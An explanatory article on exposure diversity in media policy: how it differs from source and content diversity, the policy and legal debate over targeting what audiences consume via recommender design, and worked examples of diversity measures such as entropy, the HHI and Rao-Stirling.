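# Exposure diversity: measuring the variety of what audiences actually consume

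## What exposure diversity is

Exposure diversity is the variety in what people actually read, watch and hear. The term comes from media policy, which distinguishes it from supply diversity, the variety of sources and content available to an audience whether or not anyone uses it. The two can differ greatly within the same society.

An invented town has 1,000 adults and ten news outlets, each with its own owner, newsroom and political outlook. The Courier has 910 readers and the other nine outlets have ten each, and nobody reads more than one outlet. Someone who counted the outlets would probably call the town well served, but counting readers shows that 91% of adults get all their news from the same newsroom. If eight of the small outlets closed, the supply would fall from ten outlets to two, but 920 adults would notice no change in what they read.

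### Source, content and exposure

The usual vocabulary for keeping these counts apart is American. Napoli (1999), in *Deconstructing the diversity principle*, broke media diversity into three components, each with parts of its own. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications in the United States, had recently put new emphasis on diversity as a goal, and Napoli wanted to turn a slogan into things a researcher could measure. The division stuck. When Loecherbach, Moeller and colleagues (2020), in *The Unified Framework of Media Diversity*, reviewed 206 journal articles on the subject, they found Napoli's among the three works that researchers cite most often to define the term. Going by the definitions they quote from it, the scheme looks like this:

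| Component | What Napoli puts under it | In the invented town |
|---|---|---|
| Source diversity | Who owns the outlets, who produces the material they carry, who works in them | Ten owners and ten newsrooms |
| Content diversity | Types of programme or format; the race, ethnicity and gender of the people featured; ideas and viewpoints | Ten political outlooks in print |
| Exposure diversity | How audiences spread themselves over everything on offer ("horizontal"); how varied each person's own consumption is ("vertical") | 910 readers for one outlet and ten for each of the rest; nobody reads two |

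The two parts of exposure diversity are easy to confuse, but they can change independently. If each of the ten outlets has 100 loyal readers, the audience as a whole is spread as evenly as possible, but each resident reads only one paper. If all 1,000 adults instead read the same three papers, each person has three sources rather than one, but seven outlets have no readers. The town has then become more diverse in what each person reads and less diverse in how its whole audience is spread across outlets.

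In the original case, the figure of 910 shows that most residents depend on one source, but not how many viewpoints they meet. The Courier might be a party organ, or it might give every party in town a fair hearing, and somebody has to read it to find out. A person may also read five outlets that all take the same line. Karppinen, in *Journalism, Pluralism and Diversity*, explains the standard distinction between external diversity, which is variety across outlets, and internal diversity, which is variety of perspective within one outlet. *Do audiences receive diverse ideas from news media?*, a 2011 study of news about European integration in Ireland and the Netherlands, found that using a variety of outlets predicted to some extent whether people received a variety of ideas. A claim about exposure diversity therefore needs to specify what is diverse, such as outlets, topics or opinions.

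### The chain policymakers assumed

For most of its history, media policy worked on the first component and expected the other two to follow. Policymakers assumed that many independent owners would produce varied content, and that audiences offered varied content would consume a variety of it. Karppinen, who traces this account to Napoli's 1999 article, points out that governments limit media concentration because they expect later benefits, not for its own sake. *Does Offline Political Segregation Affect the Filter Bubble?* (Bozdag, Gao and colleagues, 2014) similarly describes US regulators as relying on competition and antitrust law to multiply sources and leaving the rest to the marketplace of ideas, the theory that good ideas win out when many compete freely. This approach was attractive because no official had to judge an article or tell anyone what to read.

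Neither link can be taken for granted. On the first, Bozdag and colleagues report that research has found no systematic relationship between more competition and more varied content. They also cite the Dutch media scholar Jan van Cuilenburg's view that competitive markets may offer little variety while monopolies can offer a lot. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose 800 people in a town want crime stories and 200 want news of the council. Three rival papers that all print crime get about 267 readers each, and none will switch to the council because it would then get only 200. A single owner of all three could gain those 200 readers by giving one title to the council, since the other two would still serve the crime readers. Real markets are messier (readers differ in what they will pay, and some owners have political motives). Karppinen blames the lack of an established relationship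 on the field's mix of definitions and normative frameworks as well as the shortage of evidence. We therefore can't infer varied content from a list of owners.

The second link fails in the invented town because the example is set up that way, but it could also fail in a real town. A wider choice lets people put together a more varied media diet, and it also lets someone who only cares about football read about nothing else. Scarcity used to limit how narrowly people could choose. Helberger (2011) remarks in *Diversity by design* that programmes had a far better chance of finding viewers when the audience had so little else to watch that it could hardly avoid them.

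### How the idea arose

Denis McQuail, a British communication scholar, had distinguished between what media send out and what people take in before Napoli did, in his 1992 book *Media Performance*. McQuail used "content as sent" for everything that one or more channels offered, and "content as received" for the same material weighted by the size of the audience it reached. In the town, content as sent counts each of the ten outlets equally, while content as received gives the Courier a weight of 910 and each of the others a weight of ten. Weighting by audience goes well beyond counting outlets, but audience totals cannot show which outlets the same person combines.

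Five years later, Napoli (1997), in *Rethinking Program Diversity Assessment*, used the same point to criticize American broadcasting regulation. He argued that the marketplace metaphor behind that regulation assumes both that diverse content is available and that audiences expose themselves to it. Conventional assessments had looked almost entirely at availability. He proposed a method for assessing exposure and tried it on 1995 prime-time television data from Nielsen, the company that measures American television audiences. The analysis was preliminary and covered only one medium, but it showed that regulators could study exposure with ratings data, which the industry already collected for advertisers, rather than rely on assumptions about it.

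The idea then remained marginal in policy for some years, with exceptions. The Dutch media authority looked at consumption as well as production. In the United States, the FCC tried in 2003 to account for how many people each outlet could reach, and a federal appeals court criticized it the following year for neglecting how many each one actually reached.

The growth of online supply moved exposure closer to the centre of diversity policy. *Diminished, Enduring, and Emergent Diversity Policy Concerns in an Evolving Media Environment* (Napoli, 2011) describes officials losing interest in ownership. Anyone could now publish, the old newspaper and broadcasting companies were in financial trouble, and even firm defenders of ownership limits had begun to soften their position. Attention shifted to what users produced and consumed. In its 2010 review of ownership rules, the FCC asked whether it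 should replace measures of supply with a "demand side" approach, which would use consumption and audience satisfaction as proxies for viewpoint diversity.

Napoli saw that the question matters because most available content attracts tiny audiences and would barely register in a measure based on consumption. In the town, nine outlets would count for almost nothing. A regulator could respond by worrying about the Courier, or by no longer caring whether the other nine survive. Napoli also distinguished two uses of the concept that people still confuse. Officials might try to change exposure by steering attention towards some socially desired distribution, or they might use it to judge how much weight the existence of all those other sources deserves. The second use does not commit them to influencing what anyone reads.

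In *Exposure Diversity Reconsidered* (2011), Napoli argued that with so many outlets available, source and content diversity were becoming less important than understanding what people consume. In another article that year, Helberger, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, asked whether governments could legitimately help people make more diverse choices without choosing for them.

Research also shifted toward exposure, but less than talk of a turn suggests. Loecherbach and colleagues reviewed 206 articles from a search that ran up to 2018. Almost two thirds appeared in the last five years of that period, and the reviewers attribute much of the increase to worry about "filter bubbles" and "echo chambers", popular names for the idea that people online see only what they already like or agree with. Even so, 142 of the articles dealt only with supply, while 40 dealt only with exposure and 16 with both.

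### Why recommender systems brought it back

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for each user, usually from records of past behaviour. Suppose a news app has 500 fresh articles and room to show ten on a phone screen. The system uses a record of what the user has opened before, and often the records of people with similar habits, to estimate how likely the user is to open each article. It then shows the ten with the highest estimates. Whatever the user opens is added to the record and affects the next ten. Search engines and social networks rely on such systems, and Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018) note in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* that media organisations have increasingly built them into their own services. The company's commercial and strategic decisions also affect the ranking.

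Recommenders matter to exposure diversity because they break the link between what a publication offers and what each reader sees. A researcher could once buy the Courier at a kiosk and have the same paper as its 910 readers. If the Courier moves to an app with a recommender, those readers can have 910 different front pages drawn from the same 500 articles. Its content diversity, the variety of what it publishes, has not changed. To measure exposure, the researcher now needs records from the app or the readers' phones. A reader can be shown ten headlines without reading ten articles, so a figure for exposure means little unless the researcher specifies whether it counts items shown, opened or read.

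Recommenders also made it easier to change what people are exposed to. Almost no policy can reach a newspaper reader who skips the foreign pages, but a company can rewrite its ranking rules. Helberger and colleagues start from this point, arguing that filtering systems differ and that people design them, so a designer could set one up to round out a person's media diet or to include opposing views. Some computer scientists had already begun to build variety into recommendations, for the more commercial reason that lists on a single theme bored users.

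### What the term leaves out

In everyday use, "media diversity" covers several things that can change without affecting exposure diversity. The most familiar is ownership. If one company bought all ten outlets in a town and left the editors alone, source diversity would collapse, but every resident would go on reading the same pages as before. There may be good reasons to object to the power this gives the new owner, for instance over the next election, but consumption data would not measure that power.

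Exposure diversity is the variety of what audiences actually consume, so it can be low even when the catalogue is varied. A streaming service may offer 10,000 films, for example, while its customers spend nearly every evening on the same fifty.

In newsrooms, Karppinen observes, "diversity" is often a catchword for race and ethnicity in coverage or hiring. Napoli's scheme counts who works at an outlet as source diversity and who appears on screen as content diversity. Karppinen lists whether a more diverse staff produces more diverse news as an open question. Whether the audience then reads that news is a separate question.

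"Pluralism" causes the most confusion, since many writers use it as a synonym for diversity. Others use pluralism for sources and diversity for content, as Stasi (2021) records. McQuail, as summarised by Freedman (2005) in *Promoting Diversity*, used pluralism to mean a media system that was independent of the state and vigorously competitive, which he considered a precondition of diversity. Some of the confusion comes from differences between regions and disciplines. "Diversity" is the more common term in American policy debates and "pluralism" in European ones. Loecherbach and colleagues found "pluralism" mostly in law and political science, but saw little sign of a consistent difference in meaning between the two terms.

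Karppinen's own proposal is the most useful of these, because it separates a fact from a judgement. Diversity describes how much variety there is in a given respect. Pluralism is the view that such variety is valuable, and it has to be justified, usually by drawing on an idea of democracy. McQuail himself warned that a society could have more diversity "without any more of what we really value". The statement that 910 of the town's 1,000 adults read only the Courier is about diversity, and a careful count can settle it. Anyone who adds that this is bad for the town is making a claim of pluralism and has to explain what the Courier's readers are missing.

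## The argument for targeting what people consume

In 2011 Napoli and Helberger both pressed policymakers to look beyond supply, though not in the same way. Napoli mostly asked questions. If audiences attend only to a few sources that suit their tastes, Napoli wanted to know, should policymakers intervene, and what research would help them decide? Helberger was readier to answer, and argued that governments could properly help people towards more varied choices. A year later, in *Exposure diversity as a policy goal* (2012), she examined the policies of the European Union and of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, and concluded that media law could no longer afford to ignore the question. Neither writer set the case out in numbered steps. Put that way, it comes to this:

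1. Diversity policy achieves its aims only through content that people receive.
2. A varied supply does not ensure varied consumption.
3. The design of the services through which people find content can change what they consume.
4. A more varied media diet does people, or their democracy, some good.
5. Researchers can measure the variety of consumption well enough to guide policy.
6. Public bodies may legitimately act on it.

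If all six premises hold, public bodies have a reason to target what people consume as well as what is on offer. The reason isn't decisive, because a government could accept every premise and still conclude that the money would do more good paying for reporters.

The premises need different kinds of support. Whether consumption differs from supply, and whether design changes what people choose, are empirical questions. Measurement is mostly an empirical question too, although someone must first decide whether to count owners, topics or opinions. The claim that consuming varied content is beneficial is partly empirical, since researchers can find out what happens to people who read more widely, but not whether the result is better. The first premise is also partly empirical, because it depends on what diversity policy is for and whether unread content can serve that purpose. The last premise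 is legal and moral, so audience data cannot settle it.

### Does content have to be received?

The argument assumes that diverse content matters only if people consume it, since a programme that nobody watches informs nobody. Helberger acknowledges that some people reject this premise because they value diversity for its own sake, as part of a culture and of individual self-fulfilment. For them, a newsletter without readers still counts because somebody wrote it. Helberger sets this view aside because information law usually treats diversity as a means to other things, such as informed voting and open debate. That is a fair description of policy, but diversity can serve these purposes without reaching most of the people who benefit from it.

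Suppose a small paper in the invented town, with ten readers, reports that the council has overpaid a builder by 50,000 euros. One of the ten is a councillor, who recovers the money for the town. The town gains 50 euros for each of its 1,000 adults, 990 of whom have never read the paper. A measure weighted by audience would count the paper as 1% of the town's news.

A defender of the premise can reply that the article did reach someone, so perhaps content only has to reach people who can use it. This weaker claim is sensible, but it changes what a regulator should look for. The variety of the average resident's reading would no longer matter much. The regulator would instead check whether each kind of reporting has at least some readers in a position to act.

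Even the weaker version isn't quite right. A builder may decide not to overcharge because a reporter sits in on council meetings, and the town then benefits without an article being written. Small outlets also serve as a reserve. If a political party bought the Courier, its 910 readers could switch to one of the other nine papers the next morning, provided those papers had not closed. The value of these benefits surely varies from town to town, but they show that "only" is too strong.

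Napoli notes that little-used outlets carry more weight in a consumption measure if their audiences are added together. In the town, the nine outlets have 1% of readers each and 9% between them. A regulator who considered them one at a time could approve nine closures without seeing a loss of more than 1% in any one case.

A related objection is that citizens cannot follow everything, and a democracy may not need them to. Moe, Hovden and Karppinen (2021), in *Operationalizing exposure diversity*, draw on political theorists who describe an intellectual division of labour, in which most people do not watch public affairs constantly but can turn to information and experts when they need to.

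Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, each with 50 minutes a week for news, and ten public subjects to follow. If each adult follows one subject and 100 people follow each, every subject gets 5,000 minutes of attention and has 100 residents who know it fairly well. If everyone instead divides their time equally, each subject still gets 5,000 minutes, but no one spends more than five minutes on it. Each person now follows ten subjects, but the town may have lost the only residents who understood a subject such as drainage.

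The division of labour works, however, only if the people who know about drains tell the others, and the others have some reason to believe them. It also suits subjects better than viewpoints. If half the town has read only the case for a new tax and the other half only the case against it, nobody is well placed to advise anyone else. Voters also don't divide the issues on a ballot among themselves by subject. Helberger quotes the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn, who wrote in 1948 that voters "must be made as wise as possible" and should have the relevant facts and interests before them in a form that lets them compare the alternatives. Few people could meet that standard on every issue, but it helps explain why seeing only one side of a contested question is more worrying than having a narrow range of interests.

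Some critics object more bluntly that the residents could have read any of ten outlets and 910 of them chose the Courier, so the Courier is presumably what they want. Helberger and Burri (2015), in *Public Service Media and Exposure Diversity*, describe the extreme form of this position. Its supporters hold that the internet already provides diversity, that users can pick what suits them, and that governments should abolish public service media (broadcasters with a public mission, such as the BBC).

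But a choice reveals a preference only among the options a person knew about. Someone who opens one of ten headlines on a news app has not expressed a view on the 490 articles the app did not show. The preference a company infers also depends on which behaviour it counts as a choice. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan, in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, used a clone of a social media platform to measure attention separately from likes and shares. Engagement followed users' ideology much more closely than attention did. The clone could not fully reproduce the conditions of a real platform, but the difference appeared in all their studies. A company that infers taste from likes will therefore judge the same reader to be more partisan than a company that infers it from attention.

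Helberger also quotes a stronger reply from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He thinks people lack freedom if they have no taste for competing views because they have had no access to them, even if they voluntarily choose the limited range of content they consume. Helberger is uneasy about this. She observes that Sunstein's allies don't trust viewers to choose their own programmes, yet expect the same people to act as responsible citizens at the next election. She defends a freedom not to choose and not to be informed, which she thinks deserves more respect in a time of information overload.

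The better answer to the critic is that what one resident reads can affect the others when that resident votes. This answer does not require anyone to be mistaken about what they like. A person can be fully informed and sincerely enjoy the Courier without having considered how reading it might affect others.

### Making varied use possible

A government can avoid much of the difficulty by trying to make varied consumption possible without trying to bring it about. A Norwegian government commission took this approach in 2017, recommending that the state enable every citizen to use a range of independent outlets for news and current affairs. It based this on a clause in Norway's constitution that requires the state to facilitate open and enlightened public debate.

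Moe and colleagues built a method on the recommendation. They treat news outlets as resources within a person's reach, so they ask whether people use an outlet regularly, not how long they spend on it or which articles they finish. Their purpose is to find groups that regularly use few news providers, because those groups may be poorly prepared when something happens that they need to understand. They do not aim to score individuals against an ideal news diet.

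The aim is hard to apply because people who can't use a source and people who choose not to look the same in consumption data. Suppose 200 residents of the town read no local news. Hoffman, Lutz and colleagues, whose work Helberger and Burri introduce, describe three possible obstacles. People may not want varied content, may not realise how limited their current selection is, or may lack the skills to access anything else. A course or a better search page might help residents who lack skills or don't know what they are missing. But a resident who knows what is available and prefers football is exercising the freedom that Helberger defends. The regulator has to ask the 200 residents to find out how many are in that position.

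The opening premise then becomes the more modest claim that a varied supply does most of its good when people can realistically find and use it. That gives regulators a reason to look at consumption, but not to stop counting outlets.

### May public bodies act on it?

Helberger thinks a government cannot make people watch anything, and that trying to do so could violate free expression, privacy and personal autonomy. She argues that these freedoms still leave room for a government to help audiences.

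The legal part of the claim rests on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive and impart information without interference by public authority. In *Özgür Gündem v. Turkey* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that effective freedom of expression may also require "positive measures of protection", even in relations between private individuals. Helberger infers that governments can have a duty to create the conditions in which people exercise this freedom, including the ability to benefit from diverse media. If information overload now makes this harder, she argues, it could justify some government involvement.

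The case gives this conclusion little support, because a duty to protect a newspaper from violence does not imply a duty to find it readers. *Özgür Gündem* was a Turkish newspaper whose journalists and distributors had been attacked and in some cases killed, and the Court found that the state had failed to protect it.

Later case law comes closer to supporting this argument. *European Court of Human Rights judgments on the right to freedom of expression* reproduces a passage from *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), in which the Court said that states must create a framework to "guarantee effective pluralism" in audiovisual media. Having several channels was not enough, nor was a theoretical chance for newcomers to enter the market. But the Court was asking for market access and diverse overall programme content, which both concern supply. The Council of Europe's *Journalism at Risk* describes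 a still broader duty to create a "favourable environment" for public debate. Together these statements make it hard to argue that European governments must not intervene. They do not establish that a government must ensure varied consumption, and Helberger herself insists that any measure must respect the rights of users, publishers and intermediaries.

Her practical proposal, "diversity by design", is an attempt to stay within those limits. It means building a service to help people make varied choices. Her main example is the electronic programme guide, the on-screen menu television viewers use to choose what to watch. When a viewer selects a programme about Islam, the guide could list others on the same topic from different perspectives. If 80% of someone's viewing is sport, it could suggest another category, which the viewer would be free to ignore.

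Someone still has to decide what the guide should suggest, and Helberger does not want it to be a minister. She thinks a government that dictated search results would in all likelihood be acting unconstitutionally, and that governments probably should not make the final decision about what is diverse enough. They could require guides to promote a diverse choice and let the providers define it, or give the task to public broadcasters. For the time being she leans towards research, guidance and incentives. In *Diversity label* (2011) she explored the potential and limits of transparency as another approach. The options differ in how much they require a government to judge:

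| What the government does | What it has to decide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Measures consumption and publishes totals | What to count | Privacy, if it collects individual records |
| Funds research or offers guidance | Which work to support | Conditions attached to the money |
| Gives a public broadcaster the task of guiding its audience | The broadcaster's remit | The broadcaster's independence |
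| Requires services to promote a diverse choice that they define | Whether a service has complied | The service's editorial freedom |
| Dictates rankings | What people should see | Censorship |

A suggestion can be manipulative even when people are free to ignore it, especially if they don't know why they are seeing it. According to Helberger and Burri, Helberger later argued that public broadcasters could use advertisers' profiling techniques to nudge audiences towards more varied programmes. But she said they should not do so without a body of ethics for algorithmic media, which did not yet exist in 2015.

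Defenders of nudging usually reply that audiences are already being influenced. Helberger (2014), in *Developing the user perspective in the plurality dialogue*, points out that many online intermediaries exist to influence choices. Media law has long done so too. European rules, for instance, let states require that general-interest content be given a prominent place. This is all true, but it shows only that people are not free of influence now. A government's ranking is more worrying than a company's because much of the news is about the government.

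Autonomy can also be a reason to intervene. Users of personalised programme guides have complained that their lists were slow to include new channels, so they learned of niche channels by accident or not at all. Helberger suggests that guides should regularly show people new sources and let them reconsider their earlier preferences. The Dutch guide iFanzy had a "surprise me" button that offered programmes at random. Neither approach requires an official view of which programmes are valuable, and both are easier to justify than a guide that steers viewers towards approved content. In *Exposure diversity as a new cultural policy objective in the digital age*, Burri also looks for "subtle ways of intervening" that safeguard individual rights.

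Helberger gives the privacy objection less space than it deserves. She notes that a guide that recommends the unfamiliar would have to monitor what people normally look for, says that the question lies beyond her article, and later asks for procedures to protect users. A record of someone's reading can reveal an illness, a religion or a political allegiance. The seriousness of the problem depends on what the record is for. A regulator who wants to know what share of the town reads only the Courier can survey volunteers and publish a percentage, but a broadcaster that recommends a documentary to a viewer because she has watched no news for a month needs a record of what she watched.

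*Censorship.* A government that can move varied sources up a ranking can also move its critics down. Notes published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) list the risk that governments or political elites will exploit visibility rules to control what people see, and express doubt that supposedly independent bodies can escape political influence. Helberger and Burri mention a study by Damian Tambini of public service media in 56 countries, and point out that in many countries the state still administers these broadcasters. The British case for letting the BBC guide its viewers does not automatically apply there.

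Leaving exposure alone does not prevent the state from influencing it either. An anonymous reviewer of Helberger's 2011 article pointed out that governments can use the abundance of content to draw attention away from an uncomfortable voice without banning it.

### The American problem, and the speaker's side

In the United States the same proposals face a harder test, because the First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech and American courts have not derived from it a general duty to secure pluralism in the media. *Media Diversity Policies for the Public* traces diversity policy to the First Amendment assumption that the public welfare requires information from "diverse and antagonistic sources". That assumption has helped to justify limits on who may own broadcasters, but it gives much less support to an official who wants to change how a platform ranks content.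 In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated the curation of a social media feed as the platform's own expression, and said that a state may not interfere with it to advance its own idea of ideological balance. The Court left open how the principle applies to feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour.

Napoli and Sybblis (2007), in *Access to Audiences as a First Amendment Right*, had proposed another route, starting from the speaker. American media policymakers usually focus on access to the media, which they justify by the audience's need for diverse sources. Outside the media, courts have also recognised that speakers have their own interest in being heard. In *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), a case about a local restriction on sound amplifiers, the Supreme Court said that free speech exists so that a citizen may "reach the minds of willing listeners", and that this requires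 an opportunity to win their attention. Napoli and Sybblis argued that regulators and courts should give this right of access to audiences comparable weight in electronic media. They expected this to make media access rules easier to defend in court.

Judges have sometimes considered how much of an audience a speaker can reach. In 1992 the Supreme Court considered whether members of the Krishna movement could solicit inside the airport terminals run by New York's Port Authority. They could already do so on the pavements outside, which the overwhelming majority of airport users crossed. According to Napoli and Sybblis, the restriction denied the group access to at most 3% of the people it wanted to reach, and the Court found that acceptable.

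The speaker's side of the argument explains, as the audience's side does not, why a minority broadcaster might have a complaint even if every viewer were content. Helberger uses it as a further argument for intervention, because newcomers and programmes for minorities have the most trouble being found. But a right to an opportunity to win attention might entitle a small outlet only to a place where people will see it, not to be opened or read. The classic cases also concern streets and parks, whereas a company owns the news app. If only ten headlines fit on the screen, an outlet that a court adds displaces one that the company chose. After *Moody*, the company has a strong free-speech objection to that.

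### A measure and a target

Public bodies can monitor what people consume or set targets for it. Monitoring means recording how varied consumption is in order to understand it. A target is a figure that somebody must reach, and they gain or lose depending on whether they do. Monitoring relies on fewer of the argument's claims, because a regulator can usefully learn that 91% of a town depends on one newsroom without first showing that better design would change this.

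People often suspect that monitoring will lead to a target. Helberger recounts that when Ofcom, the British communications regulator, included consumption in its definition of media plurality, a House of Lords committee was unsure whether Ofcom meant that policy should actively stimulate demand for diverse viewpoints. The suspicion had some basis, since the same committee advised the government and the BBC to consider giving the broadcaster this kind of responsibility for its online news.

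A target changes the behaviour of the people who have to meet it, and the easiest way to raise the figure is often not what the regulator had in mind. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people are judged by it. The British government floated a standard under which plurality would be sufficient if consumption was high and consumers were "actively multi-sourcing". Helberger objected that the right mix matters more than the number of sources, an objection that becomes more pressing if the number is written into law.

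Imagine that a law fines a news app company unless its average user opens items from at least four publishers a week. That user now opens 20 articles a week, 18 from the Courier and two from the Herald. The company starts sending alerts with the weather from a third publisher, football scores from a fourth and lottery numbers from a fifth, and the user opens one of each. The count rises from two publishers to five, so the company has complied. But the user still opens 18 Courier articles and has seen no new account of anything that matters to the town.

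The regulator could respond by excluding weather, scores and lotteries. The company could then show the same news agency report under three different mastheads. To stop that, officials would have to judge whether two articles differ in a way that counts. Each fix to the target brings them closer to making the decisions about content that Helberger did not want them to make.

A better formula does not remove the problem. Suppose the law instead bars any publisher from supplying more than half of what a user reads. The company hides 16 of the Courier's 18 articles, which leaves two from each paper. This meets the target exactly, but the user now reads four articles a week instead of 20.

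Supply targets have similar weaknesses. Napoli cites Burri's doubts about requiring online video services to stock a quota of European works, since viewers might not choose them. A service could fill the quota with cheap old films that it never expects anyone to play. A consumption target would prevent this, but it would give the company a motive to inflate its viewing figures.

Consumption data collected for monitoring can also become a target. If a regulator uses the data to decide whether the Courier may buy two of its rivals, the Courier has a reason to make its readers' habits look varied until the inquiry ends. The regulator could make this harder by using several measures and not saying in advance which figures would be decisive, but the Courier could then fairly complain that it does not know what rule it has to satisfy.

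## Measuring how varied one person's consumption is

To say whether one person's reading is more varied than another's, or whether it has narrowed over a year, a researcher has to turn the list of what each person opened into a number. Many formulas do this, and different formulas can rank the same two people in opposite orders.

Two people in the invented town use the Courier's app. In one week, reader A opens ten articles, seven about politics, two about sport and one about science. Reader B opens nine, three each about football, rugby and cricket. Several standard measures give B a higher diversity score, although most people would probably say that A reads more widely.

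### Variety, balance and disparity

In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) compared how fields from ecology to economics use the word "diversity" and found that they all draw on three properties: variety, balance and disparity. Variety is the number of categories a person uses. If readers A and B both read about politics, sport and science, each has a variety of three. Balance is how evenly a person divides consumption among the categories. If B divides it equally while A gives politics 70%, B's reading is more balanced. Disparity is how different the categories are from one another. Politics, sport and science differ more than three ball games do.

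Stirling considers all three necessary, so a measure that leaves one out can mislead. For example, a collection of twenty beetle species is less diverse than a smaller collection that includes reptiles and mammals. Disparity alone isn't enough either. Stirling suggests that an electricity system that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources might reasonably be called less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources. A's reading is unbalanced in the same way, though less severely, so the case for B has some merit.

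### Measures that use only shares

In the table below, pᵢ is the share of a person's articles in category i, N is the number of categories the person used, and n is the number of articles. The distance d runs from 0 for identical things to 1 for things with nothing in common. The distances here are invented. Any two of A's categories are 0.9 apart, any two of B's are 0.1 apart, and articles in the same category are 0 apart.

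| Measure | Formula | What it captures | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | N | Variety | 3 | 3 |
| Shannon entropy (H) | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | Variety and balance | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Normalised entropy | H ÷ ln N | Balance | 0.73 | 1 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) | Σ pᵢ² | Variety and balance; high means concentrated | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Effective number, from entropy | e^H | Variety and balance | 2.23 | 3 |
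| Effective number, from HHI | 1 ÷ Σ pᵢ² | Variety and balance | 1.85 | 3 |
| Rao-Stirling diversity | Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ, over all ordered pairs of different categories | All three | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Average distance between items | Σ d(a, b) ÷ n(n − 1), over all ordered pairs of different articles | Mainly disparity | 0.46 | 0.075 |

*Platforms and Exposure Diversity* (Ranaivoson and Domazetovikj, 2023) sorts the measures that exposure projects use into counts, percentages, "dual" indexes such as entropy and the HHI, and distances. All the measures in the table down to the effective numbers belong to the first three groups and do not account for how different the categories are.

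The HHI is the easiest dual index to compute by hand. For A, the squared shares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which sum to 0.54. This is also the chance that two articles picked at random from A's list, with replacement, come from the same category. American competition officials use the index to judge how concentrated a market is, usually with shares in percent, which turns 0.54 into 5,400.

Subtracting the HHI from 1 gives 0.46 for A. Stirling calls this quantity "Gini", but most researchers use that name for the Gini coefficient, which is a different measure. The Gini coefficient is based on the gaps between shares, summed over all ordered pairs: Σ |pᵢ − pⱼ| ÷ 2N. It is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one of many categories accounts for all consumption. A's Gini coefficient is 0.40.

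Entropy is the sum of each share multiplied by minus its natural logarithm. This multiplier is larger for smaller shares, so categories that a person seldom opens still add noticeably to the total. Politics contributes 0.25 to A's total, sport 0.32 and science 0.23, so the two sport articles add more than the seven politics articles. The sum is 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.

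An entropy of 0.80 nats is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it to an effective number of categories. A's reading is as varied as if it were divided equally among 2.23 categories. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, explains why this scale behaves better than entropy. Suppose A also listens to ten podcasts, split seven, two and one over three new subjects. The combined diet has twice as many categories in the same proportions. Its effective number doubles, from 2.23 to 4.46, but its entropy only rises from 0.80 to 1.49.

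*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) applies the effective number to comments on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities, and on Moltbook, a similar forum for AI agents. A user who comments equally in five communities gets a score of 5. The study then uses each user's score as the number of their most active communities to keep, which removes those the user rarely comments in.

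A has two effective numbers, 2.23 and 1.85, because both formulas belong to a family called Hill numbers: (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)). Setting q to 0 gives the plain count of 3, letting q approach 1 gives 2.23, and setting it to 2 gives 1.85. As q rises, rarely used categories matter less, so the choice of q is a decision about how much A's single science article should count. (With only ten articles it may also be a fluke, since small samples distort these scores.)

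The choice of measure can change how a study classifies somebody. *Editorial Trajectories in Wikipedia Reflect Underlying Hyperlink Structure* (2026) compares each Wikipedia editor with a hypothetical one who works equally in two subject communities, the least diverse case it treats as non-trivial. That hypothetical editor has an entropy of 0.69 nats and an inverse HHI of 2. Generalists must exceed both values, and specialists must exceed neither. A, with an entropy of 0.80 and an inverse HHI of 1.85, exceeds only the first and so would be neither a generalist nor a specialist.

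Normalised entropy has a worse problem. It divides entropy by its highest possible value, ln N, so that scores run from 0 to 1 and look easy to compare. If N counts only the categories a person used, someone who opens five politics articles and five sport articles gets a perfect 1, although the Wikipedia study treats the same even split as the lowest level of diversity. A could go from 0.73 to 1 by giving up science and dividing the week equally between politics and sport, even though A would then be reading about fewer subjects.

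Dividing by the logarithm of the number of categories available, whether or not the person used them, avoids this. If the app has ten categories, the two-topic reader scores 0.30 and A scores 0.35. However, both scores now depend on how many categories the app's designers happened to create. The original version is also undefined for a person who uses only one category, because the entropy and ln 1 are both zero, so the researcher has to set that score by hand.

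### Adding distance

None of these corrections gives A a higher score than B, because the formulas treat football and rugby as just as different from each other as politics and science. Rao-Stirling diversity, which adapts an index by the statistician C. R. Rao, weights each pair of categories by the distance between them.

For A, the products of the shares are 0.14 for politics and sport, 0.07 for politics and science, and 0.02 for sport and science. They add up to 0.23, or 0.46 when each pair counts in both orders, and multiplying by the distance of 0.9 gives 0.41. For B, the products counted in both orders add up to two thirds, and multiplying by the distance of 0.1 gives 0.07, so A now scores much higher than B. The score is the average distance between two articles picked at random from the person's list, with the first again put back before the second is picked.

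Published figures are comparable only if the studies counted pairs the same way. Stirling and van Dam both count each pair once rather than twice, which halves the scores to 0.21 and 0.03. The ranking stays the same, but a 0.21 in one study and a 0.41 in another may come from identical reading.

Computer scientists more often leave out the shares and average the distances between all pairs of items in a list. This gives 0.46 for A and 0.075 for B. The calculation is the same as Rao-Stirling except that it never compares an article with itself, which makes the result larger by a factor of n ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of articles. The difference is negligible with hundreds of articles, but it matters in short lists. Two articles that are 0.9 apart have an average distance of 0.9, and so do ten articles that are all 0.9 apart. Rao-Stirling gives 0.45 to the pair and 0.81 to the ten. A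 researcher who uses average distance on short lists therefore doesn't account for the number of different things people open.

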